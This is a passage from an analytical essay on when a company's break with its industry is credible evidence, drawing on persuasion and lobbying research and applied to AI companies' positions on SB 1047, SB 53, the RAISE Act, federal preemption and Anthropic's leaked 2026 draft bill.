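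A share prospectus carries a different liability, because American law lets investors sue over a material falsehood or omission in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Companies therefore have good reason to warn of everything that could go wrong. The risk section in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A careless company with good lawyers might have included the same warning, so it is weak evidence of concern for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, also objects that the prospectus covers the dangers to investors at length but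 includes little about those to the public.

Specific statements of fact are more useful because investors can show when they are false. During the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP told investors that up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day were escaping. The government later estimated more than 50,000, and in 2012 BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle securities fraud charges over its figure. An AI company that falsely told investors its bioweapon filters covered every conversation could face a similar case. It does not run that risk by warning that AI might endanger humanity or by speaking in favour of regulation.

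## How regulators and the public respond to a company that breaks ranks

Most legislators and customers react to the news that a company has broken with its industry. Few legislators, and hardly any customers, will first compare its lobbying records with its safety incidents. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a similar reaction to people who argue against their own interest.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

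People expect speakers to say what suits them, so when a speaker says the opposite, listeners tend to conclude that the facts compelled the statement. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested this in a 1978 experiment that Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town whose main employer could either overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk permanently polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor spoke in favour of the overhaul. Some participants learned whether he had past ties to industrial or environmental interests, and some learned whether he was speaking to the company's workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

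The lawyer's speech was more persuasive when his background or audience had led participants to expect the opposite position. When they had expected the position he took because he had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but had a slanted view of the facts. When they had expected it because he was speaking to environmentalists, they thought he was insincere and was telling his audience what it wanted to hear.

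A company that breaks ranks can convince people that it is sincere and still leave them doubting that it is right. For example, an oil company that tells an industry conference that a methane rule is workable is clearly not flattering its audience, but it may still be wrong about what smaller producers can afford.

The effect does not always appear. Wood cites two studies that failed to find some of the predicted results, perhaps because the listeners had not formed the expectations the researchers intended. The usual size of the effect is also hard to estimate. *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, a meta-analysis, found that differences between speakers explained 9% of the variation in persuasion, equivalent to a correlation of 0.3. But that figure is probably too high, because it covers all kinds of differences between speakers and includes only studies with statistically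 significant findings.

### Arguing against one's own group

A company that breaks ranks opposes its industry's position, but it may not be acting against its own interest. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, found that people react differently to opposing a group's position than to acting against one's own interest.

Sixty-six students read the opening of an essay about who should receive a university scholarship. In one version, the scholarship would go to a single student, and the writer argued either for himself or for another finalist. In the other version, it would go to the members of one group. The writer, a Black student whose parents had not attended the university, argued either for minority students or for the children of alumni. Participants then rated his trustworthiness from −3 to 3.

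| What was at stake for the writer | Argued for his own side | Argued for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| His own scholarship | 0.83 | 1.86 |
| Scholarships for his group | 1.36 | 0.87 |

The writer seemed more trustworthy when he argued against his own interest, which explained about 13% of the variation in those ratings, but not when he argued against his group's interest. The small drop in the table for the group case could easily be chance. Petty and colleagues suggest that someone who argues against his group can look either fair-minded or disloyal, and that the two impressions offset each other. In a follow-up with 48 people, the ratings were almost identical whether the writer supported his own group or another (1.38 and 1.42).

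However, people read more carefully when a writer argued against his own group. In a second experiment, 288 students read a full article in favour of tuition breaks for one of the two groups, with either strong or weak arguments. When the writer supported his own group, the strong arguments were barely more persuasive than the weak ones, with average support of 5.04 and 4.83 on a nine-point scale. When he supported the other group, the averages were 5.94 and 4.65. This effect came mainly from readers who don't usually enjoy thinking hard, because the others weighed the arguments closely in either case.

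Personal sacrifice can instead make readers less careful. Petty and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the same kind of readers paid less attention to the quality of a speaker's arguments when he went against his own interest, apparently because they trusted him and saw less need to check.

These experiments tested students' reactions to individuals, and people may judge companies differently. Toenshoff's airline experiment showed that customers reward companies for popular positions, but it did not test whether they trust a company more for opposing its own interest. If the results carry over to companies, people who see a company quarrel with its industry will examine its arguments more closely without trusting it more. People who think it is giving up profits will trust it more and examine its arguments less. This lack of scrutiny is risky because a rule that raises a company's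 costs looks like a sacrifice to anyone who doesn't know that it raises competitors' costs more.

### When a biased adviser is most informative

Even a perfectly rational official should pay special attention to unexpected advice. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modelled how a rational decision-maker should use imperfect advisers. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies this reasoning to foreign policy and argues that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

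Suppose a regulator thinks a proposed rule has a 50% chance of being workable. The regulator can consult a neutral engineer or a company known to dislike regulation.

| | Neutral engineer | Company that dislikes regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of endorsing a workable rule | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of endorsing an unworkable rule | 20% | 2% |
| Regulator's belief that the rule is workable, after an endorsement | 80% | 95% |
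| Regulator's belief that the rule is workable, after opposition | 20% | 38% |

The company's opposition is weak evidence that the rule could not work, because the company would probably have opposed it even if it could. Its endorsement is stronger evidence that the rule could work than the engineer's endorsement is, because the company would almost never endorse a rule that could not work.

This only holds if the regulator knows which way the company is biased. Suppose a rule would burden the company's competitors so heavily that the company would endorse it 90% of the time if it were workable and 70% of the time if it were not. The endorsement should then raise the regulator's confidence that the rule is workable from 50% to only 56%. A regulator who mistook the company for an ordinary opponent of regulation would be 95% sure. Officials can easily make this mistake when a company breaks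 with its association, because they may assume that all the members have the same interests.

Calvert also shows that a rational decision-maker should sometimes seek out like-minded advisers. A minister who wants to repeal a rule expects campaigners to object, so their objections will seldom change the minister's mind. An oil company that usually favours repeal might change it by asking the government to keep the rule.

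### How modest voluntary measures reduce support for a law

A company that breaks ranks often announces its own safeguards at the same time, which can reassure people who would otherwise have kept asking for a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested for this effect among voters, environmental activists and government officials.

In the study described in Malhotra (2019), participants first said how strongly they supported strict environmental regulations, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then read about voluntary measures companies might take instead. These were either demanding (for example, making containers from 70% recycled material) or modest (30%), and either half of the companies or all of them took part. Participants then said again how strongly they supported the strict regulations.

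The researchers used the answers to simulate political contests over regulation. Supporters of regulation won 68% of the simulations when there were no voluntary measures, 16% when every company adopted modest measures, and 4% when every company adopted demanding ones. The modest measures therefore reduced the supporters' win rate by about four-fifths as much as the demanding ones did, presumably at a much lower cost to the companies.

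How many companies took part affected support for regulation more than how strict the measures were. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported in a working paper that modest programmes reduced this support only when nearly all companies joined. In the published version, they make the weaker claim that the effect was strongest when all companies joined.

A single company's safeguards would therefore probably do little to reduce support for a law, although the experiments never tested one company acting alone. Support is more likely to fall if competitors adopt a weak version of the same safeguards. For example, the 16 AI companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House met only about half of the indicators on average, but announcements like theirs, made by many companies, reassured people in the experiments.

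Companies have good reason to use this strategy. In a model from *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), a firm that might be regulated restrains itself to prevent regulation, while activists boycott it to make regulation more likely. The result isn't always bad for the public. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that self-regulation can be easier to arrange than a law, but that its benefits depend on companies making a genuine effort. Malhotra suggests that independent bodies audit voluntary measures and publish the results, so that people can respond to what companies do as well as to how many have signed up.

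### Alliances with former opponents

A company that opposes its industry's position may ally with campaign groups, as BP and Alcoa did in the US Climate Action Partnership. Such an alliance can look like strong evidence that the proposal it supports is good, because companies and campaign groups normally disagree.

Some evidence suggests that diverse lobbying coalitions are more successful. Early studies found that lobbying in a coalition had no effect on success or was associated with failure, according to Dodyk's review. Later studies found that the effect depends on who joins and on the issue. Junk found in 2019 that diversity helped coalitions only on issues that attracted a lot of attention. Dwidar found in 2022 that coalitions had more influence on federal agencies' rules if they included different types of organisations with different partisan leanings.

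*Why Interest Groups With Divergent Goals Collaborate* (Choi, 2026) examined public comments on American greenhouse gas rules from 2010 to 2020. Comments that companies and environmental groups wrote together contained more useful information than those they wrote separately. An earlier version of the study, *Teaming Up Across Political Divides*, also found that joint comments were closer to the final rules and that EPA officials cited them more often.

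Choi's explanation is that both sides want a rule that works. Once Congress has set the goal, a company and an environmental group may still disagree about how far to cut emissions, but neither gains from a rule that relies on unsuitable equipment. They can improve the details together by combining the company's knowledge of its plants with the environmental group's knowledge of the science. Choi did not find enough evidence that diversity alone made comments more influential, which suggests that officials respond to what the comments contain, not just to the unlikely alliance behind them.

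A company might also join an environmental group to improve its image. Choi found that companies involved in climate controversies were less likely to form these partnerships, which counts against that explanation. But environmental groups may have refused to work with those companies.

### How a diverse coalition can win with less information

Dodyk's model, in which allied groups can hide unfavourable studies, offers a less favourable explanation of why diverse coalitions succeed. When neither group needs the other's help to persuade the policymaker, a coalition can work as follows:

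1. Each group prefers its own version of the proposal. If they lobby separately, each risks getting the other's, which is worse the further apart they are. They therefore agree on a compromise.
2. The first group pays for a study of the compromise. If the result is favourable, they show it to the policymaker and stop.
3. If the result is unfavourable, the second group pays for another study of the same proposal. If that one is favourable, they show it and hide the first.
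4. The policymaker sees one favourable study in either case, allows for the chance that the groups hid another, and accepts the proposal if it still looks better than the alternative.

The values Dodyk uses for the model's figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the policymaker accepts any proposal that is at least 50% likely to be good. Out of 100 disputes, the results would be roughly:

| | Groups lobby separately | Groups form a coalition |
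|---|---|---|
| Policymaker accepts a proposal | 51 | 45 |
| Accepted proposal is good | 31 | 23 |
| Accepted proposal is bad | 20 | 22 |

When the groups lobby separately, they succeed in 51 disputes, and each gets its own version in about half of them, or roughly 26. The coalition's compromise succeeds in 45, so both groups may prefer it. The policymaker does worse with the coalition because it brings fewer good proposals and slightly more bad ones.

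In 15 of the coalition's 45 successes, the groups have hidden an unfavourable study. Only 5 of those 15 proposals are good, so a policymaker who saw both studies would give such a proposal about a 33% chance of being good and reject it.

Groups that want nearly the same thing would rather compete, because two separate proposals give their side more chances to win and each group would accept the other's version. Groups that are too far apart can't find a compromise that both would pay to study. Hiding studies therefore suits groups that differ moderately. A researcher who counted successes could find that diverse coalitions do well and wrongly conclude that they provide better information.

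Choi's evidence does not rule this out, because Choi measured information with software that picks out specific items in submitted comments and cannot detect what the groups left out. Dodyk, in *An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions*, adds that a coalition may cover more aspects of a policy than its members would separately, without giving the policymaker more valuable information.

However, Dodyk has not tested the model on data. The model also assumes that the groups care only about getting a proposal they like, though Dodyk expects that relaxing this assumption would not change the main results. Choi assumes that the groups also care about how well the proposal works. Unlike an environmental group, a company that joined for publicity may have no obvious reason to want a rule that works.

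Both accounts could be right about different stages of policymaking. Allies may hide bad news while trying to get a law passed, then share what they know once it has passed and they have to work under its detailed rules. The US Climate Action Partnership's blueprint proposed weak emissions targets and free permits. That could have been an honest compromise to win votes, so the blueprint alone does not show whether the partnership's members withheld anything.

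### How a company can make its dissent more credible

If a company wants regulators to believe it, it should speak early, while its trade association is still fighting the rule and nobody knows who will win. Its competitors then have time to punish it, but also to answer its arguments in public.

The company should also endorse a specific text and say which amendments would make it withdraw its support. For example, if it supports a clause requiring independent tests before release, anyone can check whether its lobbyists later try to weaken that clause.

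A company that breaks ranks should support its claims with data that others can check. To avoid suspicion that it is hiding studies, it can announce each test in advance and promise to publish the result, so that outsiders would notice if one went missing. If Petty and colleagues' findings apply to companies, people will read a dissenting company's claims more closely, so good evidence should persuade them better than a story about the company's courage.

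Finally, the company should disclose what it would gain from the rule and propose a version that reduces the gain. Suppose a large manufacturer already meets a proposed standard that its smaller competitors would struggle to afford. It could support public funding to help them comply, or ask for a standard strict enough that it would have to change its own factories too. It should not simply ask regulators to exempt the smaller companies if their products are just as dangerous.

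An insincere company could easily speak early, and could endorse a specific text if it expected the bill to be defeated. It would find it harder to promise to publish tests it might fail, or to give up the advantage that made it support the rule.

### How a regulator can use the disagreement

When a company breaks ranks, the regulator can send the company's claims and data to its competitors for a reply. In the version of Dodyk's model where groups can choose how much to investigate, only competition between them reliably gives the policymaker more information. A competitor may know that a test is unreliable or that the dissenting company already holds a patent on the required equipment, and has good reason to say so.

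Competitors are biased too, so the regulator should ask them for evidence instead of general objections. Suppose the dissenter says a safety test costs $200,000 and its trade association says the test is unaffordable. The regulator can ask each member what the test would cost it and how it calculated the figure. If a company that opposes the rule admits it could afford the test, the admission is especially informative, for the reason Calvert gives. If only the small companies report high costs, the regulator may be able to help them without weakening the rule for everyone.

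The regulator should also question new allies separately. It can ask each member of a joint campaign to list every relevant study it has commissioned, including unfinished ones, and to hand over the results. There has to be a penalty for omissions, because a member that hid an unfavourable study would otherwise have little reason to disclose it.

A regulator learns less from asking competitors when they all benefit from staying silent, as American cigarette makers did before Liggett settled. In such an industry, the regulator needs its own tests and the power to demand documents.

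## AI companies' breaks with their industry over AI legislation, 2024 to 2026

AI developers have always been less united in public than the cigarette makers were. On most of the major AI safety bills since 2024, at least one large developer has publicly disagreed with the others or with the industry's associations. The bills ranged from strict to mild, and some were much more likely to pass than others, so an observer can see how each company's position changed with the terms.

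### SB 1047: two letters and a post

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a very large model, be able to shut it down, and submit to outside audits, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (July 2025). The bill would also have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

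OpenAI, Google, Meta and the main technology associations opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California. He argued that Congress should handle the risks the bill covered instead.

In July 2024 Anthropic sent a letter offering to support the bill if legislators made substantial changes. It wanted to drop a proposed enforcement division and to stop the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of the changes. On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Five days later Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, posted that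 California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

Anthropic got the bill softened and then stopped short of fully endorsing it, which can make its letters look strategic. Amodei gave a different account in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. He had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and Anthropic, with about 500 employees, was too small to count. By his account, he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternative versions and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Those companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. An investor threatened Anthropic over the bill, and Amodei phoned Newsom to repeat the company's cautious support.

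If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic worked hard in private for a law that would have bound it, which is good evidence of sincerity. But he wrote it two years later, to answer safety advocates who doubted his record. In 2025 he had told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its required tests were too rigid. The two accounts are compatible, but he stressed different things to different audiences. The letters are firmer evidence because they show that, while the governor was still undecided, Anthropic was willing to accept a law its larger competitors rejected.

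Musk risked much less with a single post supporting the bill. He had warned about AI for a decade, and the bill would have covered xAI, so his support may well have been sincere. But he was also suing OpenAI, and xAI trailed OpenAI and might have gained from anything that slowed its rival down. His support did not predict xAI's conduct. In 2025 the company missed its own deadline for finishing a safety framework, and it released its Grok 4 model that July without a safety report.

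### Who took which side on SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly required developers to publish their own safety plans and follow them. In July 2025 it was due to include independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the bill again on 11 September, after amendments that had:

- removed the audits;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
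- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- stopped requiring developers to publish their risk assessments of models they use internally (they would send the state confidential summaries).

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the date on the amended text. According to KQED, it was the first large AI company to do so. It is the only major AI developer on the committee's list of supporters.

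The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators made further changes. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed as supporters or opponents. Google belonged to TechNet and the California Chamber, so its associations were fighting the bill while Google itself was not listed, a pattern also seen in Toenshoff's climate data. OpenAI had written separately to Newsom that August, asking him to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

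### Applying the checks to SB 53

Anthropic's endorsement was public, in its own name and tied to a specific text, so it passes the first check easily.

The bill Anthropic endorsed would require little new work from it. Anthropic wrote in its letter that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and Amodei told KQED that the required testing and disclosure was something Anthropic "actually already does". But the law would make it riskier to stop. A large developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the state can fine it for not following its own plan. A costly signal must burden a company more if it expects to break its promises. These rules meet that condition, but the difference is small because the fine is at most $1 million.

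Amodei says that some government departments have treated Anthropic with hostility partly because it is willing to fight for state laws. If so, that stance has hurt the company, but the harm is hard to separate from the effects of its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, which would have angered officials anyway.

Anthropic argued in its letter that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A sincere company would want a law for that reason, and so would one that only wanted to stop its competitors from saving money. However, SB 53 was a poor way to raise rivals' costs, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published similar frameworks. If complying cost each large developer $5 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.1% of its annualised revenue, which was about $5 billion when it endorsed the bill. Google's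 parent company would spend about 0.0014% of its 2024 revenue of about $350 billion.

The bill was also likely to pass the legislature. The state senate had approved it 37 to 0, and it was based on recommendations from a working group that Newsom had set up. Whether he would sign it was less certain after the 2024 veto, and KQED suggested that Anthropic's support might help persuade him.

These facts suggest a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. If 80% of committed companies in Anthropic's position would have endorsed SB 53, and 60% of uncommitted ones, an observer who had put the probability that Anthropic was committed at 30% should raise it to about 36%. These percentages are guesses. Endorsing the July version, which included audits, would have justified a larger increase. Amodei writes that Anthropic had drafted a stronger text that was one source for SB 53, and that Wiener weakened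 the bill to bring at least one other large company to neutrality. Anthropic's draft would be worth publishing because outsiders could then check how much more the company had been willing to accept.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from SB 53, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. The month before, he had told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so.

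SB 53 only partly exempts smaller companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They still have to publish a short transparency report, notify the state of serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Few start-ups train models that large, and the rest have none of these duties under the law.

TechNet and the other associations opposing SB 53 complained that it was too easy on small developers. They wanted the bill to cover every model above the computing threshold, whoever made it, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Their argument was reasonable, since the governor's working group had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size. But their amendment would have burdened start-ups more than the bill Anthropic endorsed.

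Sacks's charge is more persuasive as a claim about future laws. Amodei has said that SB 53 was only a beginning, and in 2026 Anthropic began asking for mandatory tests, audits and a government power to block releases. Such rules would cost far more than publishing a plan. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily. It also reports complaints on social media that Anthropic's strategy might disadvantage open-source competitors.

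Amodei also wants a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. If it applied to every AI company, those trailing Anthropic might find it harder to catch up, much as restrictions on cigarette advertising helped Marlboro. But it would also slow Anthropic, which relies heavily on its own models for research, so whether the leader gains depends on how the rule is written. For example, a waiting period that began only when a model passed some level of ability would restrain the leader first.

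In his December 2026 post, Amodei wrote that he had read public choice economics, which studies how interest groups shape government, to see whether the charge of regulatory capture had merit. He concluded that capture occurs in some industries but that the way critics applied the idea to AI made almost no sense. That is too dismissive, because an audit requirement could protect established AI companies if few auditors existed and the largest developers hired them all. Philip Morris got a law that protected its existing brands. Still, one can take the risk seriously without accepting that SB 53 was an example of capture.

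### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It resembled SB 53 but was stricter in places. According to the California committee, the act would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

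Anthropic did not endorse New York's RAISE Act. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had no official position and worried that minor violations could bring multimillion-dollar fines, putting smaller companies at risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law and greatly reduced the fines, then signed it in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result and called for federal legislation.

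Clark's objection may have been sound, but an observer who credits Anthropic for supporting SB 53 should also consider its hesitation on the RAISE Act. Both companies ended up praising that law after it had been softened and its adoption was no longer in doubt.

### The fight over federal preemption

Anthropic took a greater risk in opposing federal preemption. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. That March, OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws on advanced AI. Amodei attacked the ten-year ban in The New York Times in June, while the president's allies were still trying to pass it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it a few weeks later, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

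Amodei's position was riskier when he took it than the lopsided vote makes it look. He publicly opposed the government and several large competitors, without knowing the outcome, to keep open the possibility of laws that would bind his own company. His opposition resembles the oil companies' defence of the methane rule under Trump, and it is better evidence that Anthropic wanted regulation than its endorsement of SB 53 is. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through a defence bill. After that failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

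The next attempt to override state AI laws offered federal requirements in return. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main requirements for developers of the most advanced models covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, but not state laws on how people use AI.

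Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought its preemption clause made it worse than no law. A company could therefore truthfully say it supported the strongest federal proposal while backing a bill that would reduce regulation overall. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which became the benchmark for Anthropic's own draft.

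### Rival money in the elections

In August 2025 opponents of state AI laws launched Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups to support candidates friendly to the technology industry.

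In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei says the company did so to counter Leading the Future.

A donation commits a company more firmly than an endorsement, because it helps to elect people who may later regulate the donor. But Anthropic's $20 million donation was less than 0.1% of the $30 billion it announced on the same day that it had raised from investors. An insincere company could have afforded it just as easily, so the candidates it helped are better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the amount. A company that hoped to avoid binding rules for frontier developers would have had little reason to help candidates who wanted them, unless it expected to write the rules itself.

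Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, so OpenAI could say it had not taken a side. Voters and legislators may not draw that distinction. Because Brockman's politics may differ from the company's, an observer should record the donation as his and ask OpenAI whether it agrees with the aims of the group he funded.

### Meta and the European code

Meta broke with its main competitors in the opposite direction. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers could sign to show that they complied with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

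Meta's refusal to sign is credible evidence of what it thought, because a company that merely wanted to please officials would have signed. Meta could expect closer attention from regulators, and it looked worse because its competitors signed. It was not entirely alone, though, since dozens of large European companies had asked the EU that month to delay parts of the AI Act.

Meta's refusal to sign the code shows that it was unwilling to accept extra commitments when its competitors accepted them, so the usual excuse that acting alone would put a company at a competitive disadvantage does not apply. The refusal does not show that Meta's models were more dangerous. The AI Act applies to companies that do not sign the code, and Meta said it objected to measures that the Act did not require. Meta has also published a safety framework and let METR examine its internal AI agents.

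Signing the code was weaker evidence than refusing to sign it, because even companies that disliked the rules had reason to sign. The Act bound them anyway, and the code offered a simpler way to comply. Google, for example, signed while warning that the code and the Act could slow Europe's development of AI.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would have allowed the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended a model (Stanciuc,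 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Outside evaluators would examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report any imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways. First, it let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or any official standards. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Second, it made dangerous models harder to block. The court would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it had to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had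 sponsored SB 53, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft bill would both have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credited Anthropic's draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

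A month before the leak, safety and consumer groups had set out their minimum demands in a letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wanted government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and federal minimum standards that states could exceed. Anthropic's draft included neither the government-set standards nor the federal minimum that states could exceed. It required evaluations, but the critics doubted that evaluators who certified themselves and took money from developers would be independent.

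### Anthropic's explanations

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft bill represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, a set of public proposals from June 2026, and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He added that the text did not include everything the company wanted in law.

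In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that lawmakers treat a circulated bill as a request. He thought that offering this one so late in the year suggested Anthropic would be content with a poor compromise.

In December Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes: the company had presented its ideas as what looked like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He wrote that he had not read the text because it was a quick response to requests from congressional offices and not a serious attempt to pass a law. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that Congress should act on the text.

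Amodei also defended the role of the courts. He argued that agencies with unlimited power to block a product often have no disciplined process and can approve more than they should, while an agency that has to justify itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This is a reasonable argument about administrative law, and a company that the executive branch had recently tried to punish would have good reason to believe it. But it does not explain why the court should weigh only the harm of blocking a model, or why evaluators should need no licence.

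Under the check applied earlier, lawmakers could not have granted all of Anthropic's requests without defeating its public aim. Anthropic had supported SB 53, and Amodei says the company played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. The draft would have overridden both. On the strategic reading, Anthropic wanted credit for the state laws and also wanted a federal bill to replace them with something easier to comply with, which would also have been a form of forestalling.

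One reading is that Anthropic was sincere and its staff were careless when they translated a published framework into legal language and copied the preemption clause from the leading bill in Congress. In support of this reading, months before the leak Anthropic had publicly proposed tests and audits that could block a release, and within days of the criticism it promised to revise the preemption wording. But it made that promise only after the leak, so nobody can know whether it would have changed the wording otherwise. The draft should lower an observer's opinion of Anthropic somewhat, mainly because a company that had spent a year fighting preemption should have noticed it in its own bill.

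### The three bills before Congress in December 2026

By early December, Congress had stronger options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Power to block them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
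| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | Independent organisations | The government, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, applying government standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

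Amodei's stated position is now much closer to these bills than to his company's draft. In an essay on 30 November and in his December post, he promised that Anthropic would support internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, and limits on releases when safety requires them. He also said federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed. He did not endorse any of the three bills in the December post, but said the company would support bills or seek to amend them according to how well they matched these ideas. On paper, the SAFE AI Act matches them most closely of the three.

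The promise is specific enough to check, but parts of it had become easy to make. Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House had already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Even a company that disliked audits might well have endorsed them by then. The waiting period was less popular, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unenthusiastic reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, so his support for the waiting period is the more informative part of the promise.

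In October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate AI bill on hold. The delay supports Amodei's account of his company if Anthropic objected because the bill overrode state laws, but it supports his critics if Anthropic objected to a strong blocking power.

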